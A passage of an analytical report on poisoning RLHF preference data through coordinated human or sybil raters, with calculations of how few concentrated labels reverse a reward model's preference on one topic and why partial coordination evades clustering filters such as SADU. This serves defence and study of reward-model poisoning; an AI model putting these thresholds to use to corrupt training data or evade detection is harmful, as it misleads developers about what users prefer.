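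This argument requires every pair to have the same number of labels. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier counterexample in which some pairs had more labels than others and the scores no longer followed the majority. They also assume that each answer's score can be set independently, whereas a real reward model calculates scores from features that many answers share. Ge and colleagues had already shown that when scores are linear in the model's parameters, standard training can fail to follow pairwise majorities even if every pair has the same number of labels.

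The main limitation of the jury proposal is that, with one label per pair, the "majority" is whatever that one rater chose. Suppose honest raters prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so that A has two wins and B has one. If a coordinated rater gets the pair A and B and chooses B, then B has two wins and gets the top score. The model has followed the recorded majority, in line with the theorem, even though the majority for A and B was a single dishonest vote.

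One person may also supply every label for a prompt. OpenAI asked each InstructGPT rater to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, which produced between 6 and 36 comparisons from a single rater.

With several raters per pair, standard training ranks answers by the sum of their vote shares against each rival, which voting theorists call the Borda count, instead of by majority wins. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival three votes to two, so its vote shares add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. B's add up to 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, so B gets the higher score.

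Training on one majority label per pair, as in the jury proposal, ranks A first. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement between ordinary training and majority preference largely incidental, because it depends on developers not paying for a second label.

### How far coordinated labels move the scores

Take a large set of similar pairs, one label for each, and honest raters who choose the better answer 70% of the time. Without interference, the gap between the better and the worse answer's scores is ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. Now suppose that 10% of the labels come from coordinated raters who always pick the worse answer. The better answer's share falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, and the gap becomes:

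ln(0.63 / 0.37) = 0.53

The attack removes more than a third of the gap, but the better answer still scores higher. To reverse the order, coordinated raters would have to supply more than 28.6% of the labels. This threshold, 1 − 1/(2p), is the same as for a large jury.

The calculation changes if the coordinated labels all fall in one topic. Suppose a topic makes up 2% of a dataset, and coordinated labels make up 1% of the whole dataset but are all in that topic. They are then half of the topic's labels. The better answer's share there is 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%, and the gap is:

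ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62

In that topic, the reward model now scores the worse answer higher, although 99% of all labels are honest. In a dataset of 100,000 labels, the other 1% would be 1,000 coordinated labels, and more than about 570 would turn the gap negative.

The next table shows the same calculation for other shares. The last column covers the case where three randomly assigned raters judge each pair and the model trains on their majority label.

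| Coordinated share of the topic's labels | Share of all labels | Score gap, one rater per pair | Score gap, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 28.6% | 0.57% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.8% | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| 50% | 1% | −0.62 | −0.94 |

Like a larger panel, majority voting helps the honest raters as long as the coordinated raters' share of the labels is below the threshold. Above it, voting helps the coordinated raters, and the model learns the wrong preference more firmly. Extra raters therefore protect a topic only if honest raters provide a large enough share of that topic's labels.

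These figures assume that the model learns the topic separately from everything else. A model that couldn't distinguish the topic from others would learn from a single pool in which 69.3% of labels favour the better answer, and its gap would be 0.81 on every topic. A real reward model falls somewhere between these extremes. If honest labels on other topics favour the same qualities that make an answer good in this one, they will offset some of the damage. They help less when the topic has distinctive wording, because the model can then learn an exception for it. The calculation doesn't show how strong this protection would be in a particular model.

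*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that altering a small share of labels can sharply lower a reward model's safety scores while barely changing its general chat scores.

### Majorities in small topics

Topics of this size are common. In HelpSteer3, Korean, French and Spanish each account for about 2% of all comparisons, or between 800 and 850 pairs, and Indonesian for about 0.4%. Wang and colleagues collected at least three judgements of every pair, so each pair had a small jury, but only people who speak the language could serve on it. The honest raters who worked on English or Python can't outvote anyone in these languages, however many of them there are. To know whether honest raters are in the majority, a platform has to count them separately for each language, subject and other group of prompts that the model may learn to treat differently.

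Overall averages are a poor substitute for that count. In the 2% example, the share of labels favouring the better answer falls from 70% to 69.3% across the whole dataset, which looks like ordinary variation.

Jha's study of MultiPref shows that an overall result can stay the same when individual labels change, in this case without any collusion. Two experts and two ordinary crowd workers judged each pair. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Some of this is probably chance, since four independent raters who are each right 80% of the time would produce such reversals in about 11% of the cases where both groups are unanimous and nobody calls a tie. Yet the ranking of the six AI models in the dataset was the same whichever group's labels Jha used.

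That stability was also partly luck. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one of the six models changed rank 28% of the time, and Jha estimates that this would happen 86% of the time with ten models. Jha expects reward models to be more exposed than rankings because they train on the individual labels, but did not train one to test this.

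## How well does clustering find coordinated raters?

Clustering filters have done well in experiments where coordinated raters made up much of the crowd and voted alike on almost every question. A small group that coordinates on only a few questions is far harder to find, because two raters in a preference dataset seldom judge enough of the same pairs to reveal the coordination. When coordinated raters are rare, most of the people a filter flags may be honest, even if the filter did well in tests.

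### How SADU groups raters

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, designed a clustering filter called SADU for multiple-choice questions with one correct answer. It measures how similar each pair of raters' votes is, groups similar raters, and then uses gold questions to decide which groups to remove. In their worked example, five raters choose among three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Raters w3, w4 and w5 are sybil accounts.

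| Question | Correct answer | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 | w5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| Q2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| Q3 | 2 | 2 | – | 0 | 0 | – |
| Q4 | 0 | 0 | – | 2 | 2 | – |
| Q5 | 2 | – | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Q6 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q7 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Q8 | 2 | 2 | – | – | 1 | 1 |

A majority vote gets four of the eight questions right. Rater w1 is right every time but matches the majority on two of six questions, while the sybil account w4 matches it on all six, so an agreement check would favour w4.

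SADU starts with pairs of raters. Each shared question counts as +1 if the two gave the same answer and −1 if they didn't, and the program takes the average. It then multiplies this average by a reliability factor, which is small when the two raters share few questions:

reliability = 2 / (1 + θ^(−n)) − 1

Here n is the number of shared questions and θ is a setting. Yuan and colleagues recommend θ = 1.3, which gives a reliability of 0.13 for one shared question, 0.37 for three and 0.86 for ten, so a single matching answer counts for little.

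Raters w1 and w2 share two questions and agree on both, so their similarity is 1 × 0.26 = 0.26. (Yuan and colleagues describe this pair as sharing three questions and disagreeing on one, but their table of votes shows only two.) Accounts w4 and w5 share four questions and agree on three, so their similarity is (3 − 1)/4 × 0.48 = 0.24.

The program then clusters the raters by average linkage. Every rater begins as a group of one, and the program repeatedly merges the two groups with the highest average similarity between their members. In the example, w3 and w4 merge first, at 0.37, and then w1 and w2, at 0.26. Account w5 then joins w3 and w4 at 0.055, the average of its similarities to w3 (−0.13) and w4 (0.24). The only merger left would put all five raters together, at an average similarity of −0.20.

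To decide when to stop, the program calculates a separate threshold for each possible merger. Yuan and colleagues assume that a sybil group picks its shared answers at random. With L options, a sybil account then agrees with an honest rater on 1/L of their shared questions, and the expected similarity between the two is:

reliability × (2/L − 1)

The threshold is the average of this value over the pairs involved, plus a margin of 0.10. For the last merger in the example, the threshold is 0.003. The similarity is −0.20, well below that, so the program stops with two groups, {w1, w2} and {w3, w4, w5}.

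Votes alone can't show which of two groups is honest, so SADU's final step needs gold questions. A group gets a gold question right if more of its members answer correctly than incorrectly. If Q2 and Q8 are the gold questions, w1 and w2's group gets both right and the other group gets neither. The platform removes groups that score below a set level, which was 70% in most experiments. It postpones judgement on very small groups and on anyone with fewer than five answers. New raters join whichever group they agree with most.

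Once the three sybil accounts are removed, the remaining votes give the correct answer to seven of the eight questions. Question 6 has no votes left because only sybil accounts had answered it. The same would happen to any preference pair whose only rater was removed.

Preference labels have two options (L = 2), so the factor 2/L − 1 is zero and the threshold stays at 0.10 no matter how many questions the raters share. Two honest raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of questions, so their expected similarity is 0.16 times the reliability. This exceeds 0.10 only if they share at least six questions. Sybil accounts that agree on 82% of questions need to share only two to exceed the threshold. On sparse data, SADU's recommended settings would therefore tend to put the sybil accounts in one group but leave many honest raters in groups too small to judge.

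### What the SADU experiments found

Yuan and colleagues first tested SADU on a simulated crowd of 100 raters, in which one attacker controlled 60 accounts. Each of the 200 questions received five answers. Honest raters were right 85% of the time, and each sybil account departed from the attacker's chosen answer 10% of the time.

With two options per question, 84% of the raters flagged by the filter were sybil accounts (precision 0.84), and the filter caught 83% of all sybil accounts (recall 0.83). Majority voting was right on 51% of questions before filtering and 85% after.

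This is a good result for such sparse data. Each rater answered about ten questions, and an average pair of raters had only 0.4 questions in common. SADU could still find the group because the 60 sybil accounts formed 1,770 pairs, which together shared about 700 questions. A smaller group has far fewer shared questions to detect it by. Yuan and colleagues found lower precision when sybil accounts were a small share of the crowd, because many of them never answered the same question.

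More options made detection easier because a sybil account was less likely to match an honest rater by chance. In the standard test with four options, precision was 0.91 and recall 1.0 even when honest raters were right only 70% of the time. Splitting the sybil accounts among several attackers made detection harder. With 80% of the crowd dishonest, precision and recall both fell as the number of attackers rose from two to four.

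The researchers also added simulated sybil accounts to three sets of real human answers, about film reviews, word meanings and dog breeds. SADU usually restored accuracy to almost its level without an attack, but the result depended on the settings. On the film reviews, raising θ from 1.3 to 1.9 gave too much weight to pairs that shared few questions. The program put everyone in the honest group in one run and everyone in the sybil group in another.

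Yuan and colleagues ran SADU on ChinaCrowds, a live platform, and found a real attack on a two-option task, in which one person controlled seven of the 12 accounts. When SADU first grouped the raters, ten had given 300 answers in total, or about 30 each. It flagged all six sybil accounts present and one of the four honest raters. It then classified two newcomers correctly after six questions each. The six sybil accounts shared a bank account, so a search of the payment records could have found them without clustering.

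Yuan and colleagues did not try to catch strategic attackers, who adapt to the filter, and they limited the work to questions with one correct answer. They suggest that a platform would need other evidence, such as user profiles, to find such attackers. These limits matter for preference data because someone who wants to change what a chatbot learns has good reason to be strategic, and many preference questions have no agreed answer.

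### Other ways to find copied votes

In *Collusion-Proof Result Inference in Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2018) look for raters who submitted identical sets of answers. Skilled raters can also submit identical answers without colluding, because they will often all be right, so Chen and colleagues check how removing the repeated answers changes the result.

In Chen and colleagues' example, five raters answer ten questions, and three of them give identical answers. The majority result matches those three on every question and each of the other two on 20%. Chen and colleagues then remove two of the three copies and vote again. All three copies now match the new result on 40% of questions, and the other two raters match it on 80%. The variance of these match rates falls from 0.154 to 0.038, a change of 0.115. (The published example gives 0.176 because of an arithmetic error.) Chen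 and colleagues treat any change above 0.028, a threshold they chose by experiment, as collusion. Here, the removal raises accuracy from 60% to 80%.

The method was tested by adding simulated colluders to two real datasets. In the first, 108 raters all said whether each of the same 39 photographs showed a duck. In the second, raters sorted 333 websites into four categories, but each saw only about 12 of them.

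| Colluders' share | Ducks: majority vote | Ducks: after filter | Websites: majority vote | Websites: after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.759 | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| 30% | 0.639 | 0.742 | 0.556 | 0.578 |
| 50% | 0.324 | 0.759 | 0.531 | 0.535 |
| 70% | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.453 | 0.529 |

With half the crowd colluding, the filter completely repaired the duck results but barely improved the website results. The number of questions that raters had in common probably explains much of the difference. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time would give identical answers to all 39 duck questions less than once in a billion tries. They would agree on all of 12 shared two-option questions about once in 700 tries, and most pairs in the website data shared far fewer than 12. The voting method also mattered. When Chen and colleagues combined the website votes using GLAD, which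 estimates each rater's skill and each question's difficulty, filtering at 50% collusion raised accuracy from 0.345 to 0.637.

The website data also contained 21 groups of identical answers before anyone added colluders. Chen and colleagues marked 11 as suspect because removing them raised accuracy. That is evidence that the votes were harmful, but it doesn't show that anyone had colluded.

*RCTD* (Jin, Gong and colleagues, 2024) uses each rater's past record instead of looking for groups. Many platforms keep an approval rate, the share of a rater's earlier work that customers accepted. RCTD first lowers this rate, more so for raters with short records, so that 9 approvals out of 10 become 0.76, while 180 out of 200 become 0.86. It then weights raters by how well they fit the emerging result, and applies a penalty if the ranking by weight differs too much from the ranking by approval rate.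 New accounts therefore have trouble gaining a high weight just by agreeing with one another.

Across four datasets with 40% simulated sybil accounts, RCTD averaged 86.8% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for a standard weighting method. With 60% sybil accounts, its accuracy fell to 76.6%, below the 79.8% achieved by a method that used gold questions. Jin and colleagues also had to simulate the approval rates. They based each honest rater's rate on that person's true accuracy and each sybil account's rate on the crowd's average, so RCTD started with real information about who was competent. Approval rates on a preference platform may be much less informative, because customers often can't check the work.

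Jin and colleagues also tested SADU and found it clearly more accurate than methods without gold questions, but less accurate than one that judged raters individually. They attribute the lower accuracy to SADU treating everyone in a cluster alike. SADU's accuracy also fell slightly when the sybil accounts gave more correct answers, because their votes then looked more like everyone else's.

DuPont (2024), in *New Online Communities*, applied clustering to a much larger set of real votes from decentralised autonomous organisations. These online groups manage shared digital assets and let mostly anonymous members vote on proposals. A neural network turned each voter's activity into a list of numbers, and a clustering program grouped voters with similar lists. In a sample of 300,000 votes, DuPont flagged 9,947 of the 69,150 voters without a known name as potential sybil accounts, in 301 clusters.

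Nobody knows how many of those flags were correct, and DuPont says the method still needs to be validated. DuPont defines a sybil as a cluster of similar voters, which covers both one person with many accounts and different people acting together. The clustering also required some judgement about cluster size. DuPont's rule for discarding unusually large clusters removed one with 41,149 accounts, nearly half of all the points in the voting graph.

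### Tests on preference labels

The closest test on preference data is about automated raters. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, used the MultiPref data and replaced some of the raters with three kinds of simulated cheater:

- automated raters that submitted GPT-4's choices
- random raters
- raters who gave the dataset's most common label 90% of the time, whatever the question

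Comparing raters by simple agreement works badly here because automated raters agree with one another so often. Zhang and colleagues instead have the organiser first ask a chatbot for its own labels. Among comparisons on which the chatbot made the same choice, they then check whether two raters' labels match more often on the same comparison than on two different ones.

If answer A really is better in 80% of the comparisons where the organiser's chatbot prefers it, honest raters who are right 70% of the time choose A in 62% of those comparisons. Two such raters agree on 58% of the comparisons they share, but one rater's vote on one comparison matches the other's vote on a different comparison from the same set only 53% of the time. The five-percentage-point difference shows that both raters are responding to something in the answers that can't be inferred from the chatbot's choice.

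A rater who copies the chatbot chooses A every time. This rater agrees with an honest one 62% of the time, more often than two honest raters agree with each other, so a simple agreement score would favour the copier. But the copier's answers also match the honest rater's 62% of the time when the two answers come from different comparisons. The difference between the two rates is zero, so the copier gets no credit.

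Zhang and colleagues ran many trials with different mixes of cheaters and measured each method by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scores better than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Average AUC | A tenth of trials fell below |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement with other raters | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Same-question agreement minus different-question agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 |
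| The same difference, taking the chatbot's labels into account | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Dawid–Skene, a widely used method, alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating each rater's error rates. In their worst trials, both Dawid–Skene and simple agreement rated cheaters above honest raters. Zhang and colleagues' method avoided this, though some honest raters still scored below the average cheater. The true performance could be a little better than the table shows, since some of the original raters may have been cheating too.

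The method works well with sparse data because it scores raters individually instead of searching for groups. An average pair of MultiPref raters shares only about two comparisons, but each rater has about 180, all of which can be checked against other raters' answers. However, the method needs a chatbot similar to the one the cheaters used. When Zhang and colleagues used labels from a different model, much of the automated raters' agreement remained unexplained.

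People who agree among themselves how to vote are harder to catch, because the organiser has no copy of their plan to compare with their labels. Zhang and colleagues did not simulate such groups. They expect that catching cheaters who first form an honest opinion and then decide when to depart from it may require many verified answers. There appears to be no published test of a clustering filter against coordinated human raters in reward model data.

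Research on public leaderboards addresses a similar problem. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes looking for accounts whose preferences among models differ from those of ordinary users. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* tested a similar check on simulated votes. The check detected some forms of manipulation but had trouble with others, and the paper concludes that a thorough defence is difficult. Everyone on a leaderboard votes on the same limited set of models, so a site can compare two voters who never saw the same prompt. Reward-model data often have no such common set of items.

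Careful colluders are also hard to detect in academic peer review. In a simulation, *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) found that none of four types of detector, used alone, could tell a careful colluder from an honest reviewer.

### How many shared comparisons it takes

The evidence needed to recognise two coordinated raters from their votes alone depends on how much more often they agree than honest raters do. If honest raters are right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, two of them agree on 58% of two-option questions. Two sybil accounts like those in the SADU simulation, which each follow the attacker's choice 90% of the time, agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²).

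These rates are far apart, but a pair's agreement on only a few comparisons can easily be misleading. An honest pair that shares ten comparisons will agree on eight or more about 14% of the time. With 70 shared comparisons, the agreement rate of honest pairs typically varies by about six percentage points around 58%, and that of sybil pairs by about five points around 82%. An organiser who flags every pair above 76% would then catch about 90% of sybil pairs and wrongly flag about one honest pair in 1,000.

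The general formula for the number of shared comparisons is:

n = [(z₁ × √(a₀(1 − a₀)) + z₂ × √(a₁(1 − a₁))) / (a₁ − a₀)]²

Here a₀ is the agreement rate of honest pairs and a₁ that of coordinated pairs. The normal distribution gives z₁ = 3.09 for a false alarm rate of 0.1% and z₂ = 1.28 for a detection rate of 90%. Then (3.09 × 0.494 + 1.28 × 0.384) / 0.24 = 8.4, which squared is about 70.

A workforce of 1,000 raters has 499,500 pairs, so a test with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would still flag about 500 honest pairs. At a rate of 5%, it would flag about 25,000.

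Coordinated raters are much harder to detect if they coordinate on only some questions and vote honestly on the rest. If two raters always vote alike on 5% of comparisons and independently on the other 95%, they agree on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.58 = 60.1% overall, barely more than the 58% for an honest pair.

| Coordination between two raters | Agreement | Shared comparisons needed, 5% false alarms | Shared comparisons needed, 0.1% false alarms |
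|---|---|---|---|
| SADU-style sybil accounts | 82% | 30 | 70 |
| Always alike on half of comparisons | 79% | 40 | 95 |
| Always alike on 20% | 66.4% | 280 | 640 |
| Always alike on 10% | 62.2% | 1,200 | 2,600 |
| Always alike on 5% | 60.1% | 4,700 | 10,500 |

Halving the share of coordinated votes roughly quadruples the number of shared comparisons needed to find coordinated raters. A group that wants to change a reward model's behaviour on one topic only needs to coordinate on that topic.

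Raters in real preference datasets overlap far less than this. If two raters each label 500 comparisons chosen at random from 50,000, they will share about five (500 × 500 / 50,000). To share 70, each would have to label almost 1,900, and to share 4,700, each would have to label more than 15,000. If the organiser stops at three labels per comparison, the average overlap falls from five to 3.3. With one label per comparison, as in Anthropic's HH dataset, it is zero. HelpSteer3 divided the work among more than 6,400 raters, so two raters would share about 0.01 comparisons on average if the work was spread evenly.

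Larger groups are easier to find because an organiser can add up the evidence from many pairs. Six accounts form 15 pairs, and if each pair shares five comparisons, the total of 75 is enough to recognise SADU-style sybil accounts, provided the organiser already suspects those six. Finding them without a lead is much harder, because a workforce of 1,000 contains more than a quadrillion possible groups of six, and some honest groups will agree remarkably often by luck. Outside evidence, such as a shared device or bank account, can narrow the search to a few suspects.

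Knowing which topic a group targets also helps. Suppose a group coordinates only on one topic that makes up 5% of the dataset, and its members always agree within that topic. Thirteen shared comparisons are enough to distinguish two members from an honest pair, because honest raters who agree 58% of the time would agree on all 13 with a probability below one in 1,000. But each rater labels only about 25 of the topic's 2,500 comparisons, so two raters share an average of 0.25. The organiser would need to pool about 11 suspected accounts to reach 13 shared comparisons. If the organiser didn't know the topic and looked at all comparisons together, they would need about 65 accounts.

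An organiser can also create overlap by giving every rater the same 70 comparisons, which is 14% of the work for someone who labels 500. This would expose accounts that vote alike on everything, but it would miss a group that coordinates on one topic unless the shared set included enough comparisons on that topic. The organiser may not know in advance which topic that is.

All these figures assume that honest mistakes are independent and that every comparison is equally difficult. Honest raters who have similar tastes, or who judged many of the same easy comparisons, agree on more than 58% of comparisons, so the organiser must either raise the threshold or accept more false alarms.

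### When most flagged raters are honest

SADU's precision of 0.84 came from a crowd where 60% of accounts were sybils. Such a high share inflates precision because there are fewer honest raters to flag by mistake. Operators of platforms with ordinary identity checks would hope for a much smaller share.

The published figures imply that the filter wrongly flagged about 24% of honest raters. It flagged 83% of the 60 sybil accounts, or about 50. If 84% of all flagged raters were sybils, the filter must have flagged about 59 raters, including nine or ten of the 40 honest ones. The rate was similar in the live test on ChinaCrowds, where the filter flagged one of four honest raters, but four people are far too few for a reliable estimate.

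If both error rates stayed the same in a workforce of 1,000, the results would depend heavily on how many sybil accounts it contained:

| Sybil accounts | Sybil accounts flagged | Honest raters flagged | Share of flagged raters who are sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 498 | 95 | 84% |
| 300 | 249 | 166 | 60% |
| 100 | 83 | 213 | 28% |
| 50 | 42 | 225 | 16% |
| 10 | 8 | 235 | 3% |

If 5% of accounts were sybils, about five out of six flagged raters would be honest. For 90% of flagged raters to be sybils, the filter would have to cut its false alarm rate from 24% to about 0.5% while still catching 83% of the sybils.

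The error rates would probably change with the share of sybil accounts, so the table is only a rough guide. A large honest majority might form a tighter cluster, which would reduce false alarms. But a small sybil group would have fewer questions in common, and Yuan and colleagues found in their own tests that SADU was less precise when sybil accounts were scarce.

A filter that removes many honest raters can make majority votes less accurate, even if it removes most sybils. Suppose five randomly chosen raters judge each pair, 5% of raters are sybils who always choose the worse answer, and honest raters are right 70% of the time. Without a filter, the majority is right 78.8% of the time. A filter with SADU's two-option error rates would cut the sybil share to about 1.2%, but it would also remove more than a quarter of all votes. The majority would then be right 77.5% of the time, with ties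 settled by a coin toss.

The filter works better if the reward model trains on each vote separately, because the model can then pool votes from many pairs. Filtering raises the share of votes for the better answer from 66.5% to 69.2% and widens the gap between the two answers' scores from 0.69 to 0.81. But it also removes 27% of the labels, most of them honest.

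## Can a filter tell collusion from honest agreement?

Votes alone usually can't show whether a group agreed on a plan or its members see things the same way. People who share a language, profession, religion or political outlook also tend to vote alike. If a clustering filter removes such a group, the reward model learns only the remaining raters' preferences.

### Honest groups that vote alike

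The clearest evidence comes from studies in which many people judged the same items. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 104 Americans judge the safety of a chatbot's replies in the same 350 conversations. Any two raters therefore share 350 items, far more than in an ordinary preference dataset.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used these votes to compare how much the members of a group agree with one another and with everyone else, after correcting for chance. They divided the first figure by the second, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with everyone else. White men scored 0.218 among themselves and 0.173 with others, a ratio of 1.26, and chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". The ratio was 1.20 for Latina women and 1.13 for Black women, while neither age nor gender alone made a significant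 difference. The evidence for any one group is weak. The sample had only nine white men, and theirs was the only one of these ratios to stay significant after correcting for the number of groups tested.

A later study with more raters also found small differences. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images, most of which had already divided trained reviewers. The probability that a Black rater would give a higher harm score than a white rater was 0.57, and the probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55. Black raters aged 18 to 27 had one of the highest ratios of agreement within the group to agreement with people outside it, at 1.39.

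People in the same country also differ in their values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, offering them several answers to everyday prompts. In every country, people differed widely in whether they preferred traditional or secular answers. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells a chatbot about a loss, and some people want an answer that affirms their faith while others want one that doesn't mention religion.

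Professional training can have a similar effect. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) found that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI answers were suitable for therapy. Their disagreements followed professional frameworks, so psychiatrists from the same school of thought might well look like a bloc.

Other preferences are shared across groups. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), people preferred the safer of two answers 66.8% of the time, and location, language and experience had no significant effect on this overall preference.

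Most of the demographic differences are much weaker than the similarity between copied votes, so a filter that flags only near-identical voting would not flag most of these groups. The risk of flagging honest raters grows when the organiser lowers the threshold to catch people who coordinate on only some questions, because their overall agreement is barely higher than that of honest strangers.

### How removing a group changes the result

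Suppose 100 raters compare a spiritual answer with a secular one on many prompts about grief. Thirty are religious and choose the spiritual answer 90% of the time. The other 70 choose it 40% of the time. The spiritual answer's share of all votes is:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

The spiritual answer gets 55% of the votes, so its score is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, higher than the secular answer's. A pair of religious raters agrees on 82% of prompts, the same rate as two sybil accounts in the SADU simulation. A filter that catches those accounts would catch these raters too. Removing them reverses the preference even though nobody cheated, because the spiritual answer then gets 40% of the votes and scores 0.41 lower than the secular answer.

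Removing the religious raters is a mistake if the developer wants to know what users prefer and the raters are a representative sample, because it biases the result. Honest agreement is a reason to give a group less weight only if the shared view causes errors about what the labels are meant to measure, as a shared false belief would on a factual question.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows how an average can hide what is lost when people are left out. The study collected ratings of 21 language models from 1,500 people in 75 countries. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa, though small samples also made the rankings noisy.

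Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups of Americans choose one model for everybody. When 100 white people chose, the population as a whole appeared to do better than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white people did worse. An organiser who judged a filter by average satisfaction would have approved of excluding non-white people. In the American sample, even the most popular model had no more than a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four or fewer on offer.

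### Filtering out inconsistent raters

A filter can change many verdicts without looking for groups of raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies raters who contradict themselves. One person in the PRISM data rated the same exchange of greetings three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100.

To see how such raters affect group verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They measured how often each person gave clearly different scores to similar prompts. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

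So nearly one verdict in five depended on which honest raters were counted. This figure comes from English-speaking raters in the United States who judged prompts, and may differ for comparisons between AI answers. The rating scale could also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, because someone who gives almost every prompt 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so this filter wouldn't single out one recognisable community. It would still remove people with permissive views more often than others. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering this way would improve a reward model. The filter would protect poorly against sybil accounts, since a script can give the same answer every time.

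### Choosing the jury openly

In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the organiser decides openly whose views should count. Software learns from the judgements of raters with known characteristics to predict how each of them would judge a new item. The organiser sets how many jury seats go to people with each characteristic. The software repeatedly draws raters to fill those seats, predicts their verdicts, and combines the juries' results with a median of means, which limits the influence of any unusual jury.

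An organiser who selects for independence removes people because their votes are too alike. In jury learning, people with the same background may vote alike, and the organiser may give them seats for that reason. For the grief prompts, the organiser could reserve 30% or half of the seats for religious raters, but would have to choose a number that others can question. The similarity threshold of a clustering filter can influence the result just as much, but outsiders are less likely to notice it.

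Fixed seats also limit what sybil accounts can do. If a group has two of 12 seats, opening more accounts in its name can't win it a third. But the sybil accounts can still crowd out the group's real members. If ten real members and 30 sybil accounts claim the same background, each of the two seats has a 75% chance of going to a sybil account. Whoever controls that account then votes in the minority's name, though the minority still appears to be represented.

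Jury learning has other drawbacks for minorities. Raters have to disclose characteristics such as religion, which may be dangerous for some people. A group that the organiser didn't think of gets no seats of its own.

### Evidence from outside the votes

Timing, shared devices and payment records can help separate coordinated groups from honest ones. After collecting the DICES judgements, Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their original 123 raters for poor work. Some had worked suspiciously fast and others had given every conversation the same label, signs that don't depend on whether a rater agreed with the majority.

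Disagreement with an expert would have been a much worse test. The expert's safety label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations, usually because the expert chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe. Removing every rater who disagreed with the expert would have replaced the crowd's standard with the expert's.

Outside evidence is less useful the more common it is among honest people. Suppose one suspect group in ten is coordinated, and that shared devices are found in 80% of coordinated groups and 5% of honest ones. Finding shared devices then raises the chance of coordination from 10% to 64%. In a community where people often share computers, 30% of honest groups might have shared devices, and the same finding would raise the chance only to 23%. If the organiser removed every suspect group with shared devices, honest groups from that community would lose their votes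 six times as often as other honest groups.

Outside researchers can rarely run such checks because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, preference datasets often contain timestamps but don't reliably identify raters. Even a platform's own records won't expose colluding raters who use their own devices and work at normal speed.

### Limiting a group's weight

An organiser who can't tell whether a group is honest could keep it and cap its combined weight. Lin and colleagues did something similar with accounts that seemed to share a phone. The next table applies different caps to the 30 similar raters in the grief example.

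| Treatment of the 30 similar raters | Share for the spiritual answer | Its score minus the secular answer's |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 55% | 0.20 |
| Combined weight of 20 votes | 51% | 0.04 |
| Combined weight of 10 votes | 46% | −0.15 |
| Combined weight of one vote | 41% | −0.38 |
| Removed | 40% | −0.41 |

If the 30 raters are honest, the right gap is 0.20. If one person runs all 30 accounts, that person should get one vote, and the right gap is −0.38. Removing the accounts is wrong by 0.61 if the raters are honest, but by only 0.03 if one person runs the accounts. A cap of ten votes avoids the larger error, but it is still wrong by 0.35 in the first case and 0.23 in the second.

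Capping an honest minority's votes can change the outcome just as removing them would. Any cap below 17.5 votes makes the secular answer win. An attacker can avoid the cap by disguising sybil accounts as several unrelated groups, but the minority can't avoid it without misreporting its preferences.

### Requiring agreement across a divide

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, takes another approach. Users write short notes about misleading posts, and other users rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other, so a large but one-sided majority isn't enough. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the model that X uses to predict each rating:

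predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

μ is the general level of ratings, and i_u is how generous the rater is. The model uses past ratings to estimate f_u, the rater's position on a single scale that typically corresponds to political orientation. The note's position on that scale is f_n, and i_n measures support for the note beyond what political leaning can explain. X shows the note to the public only if i_n is above a threshold, typically 0.40.

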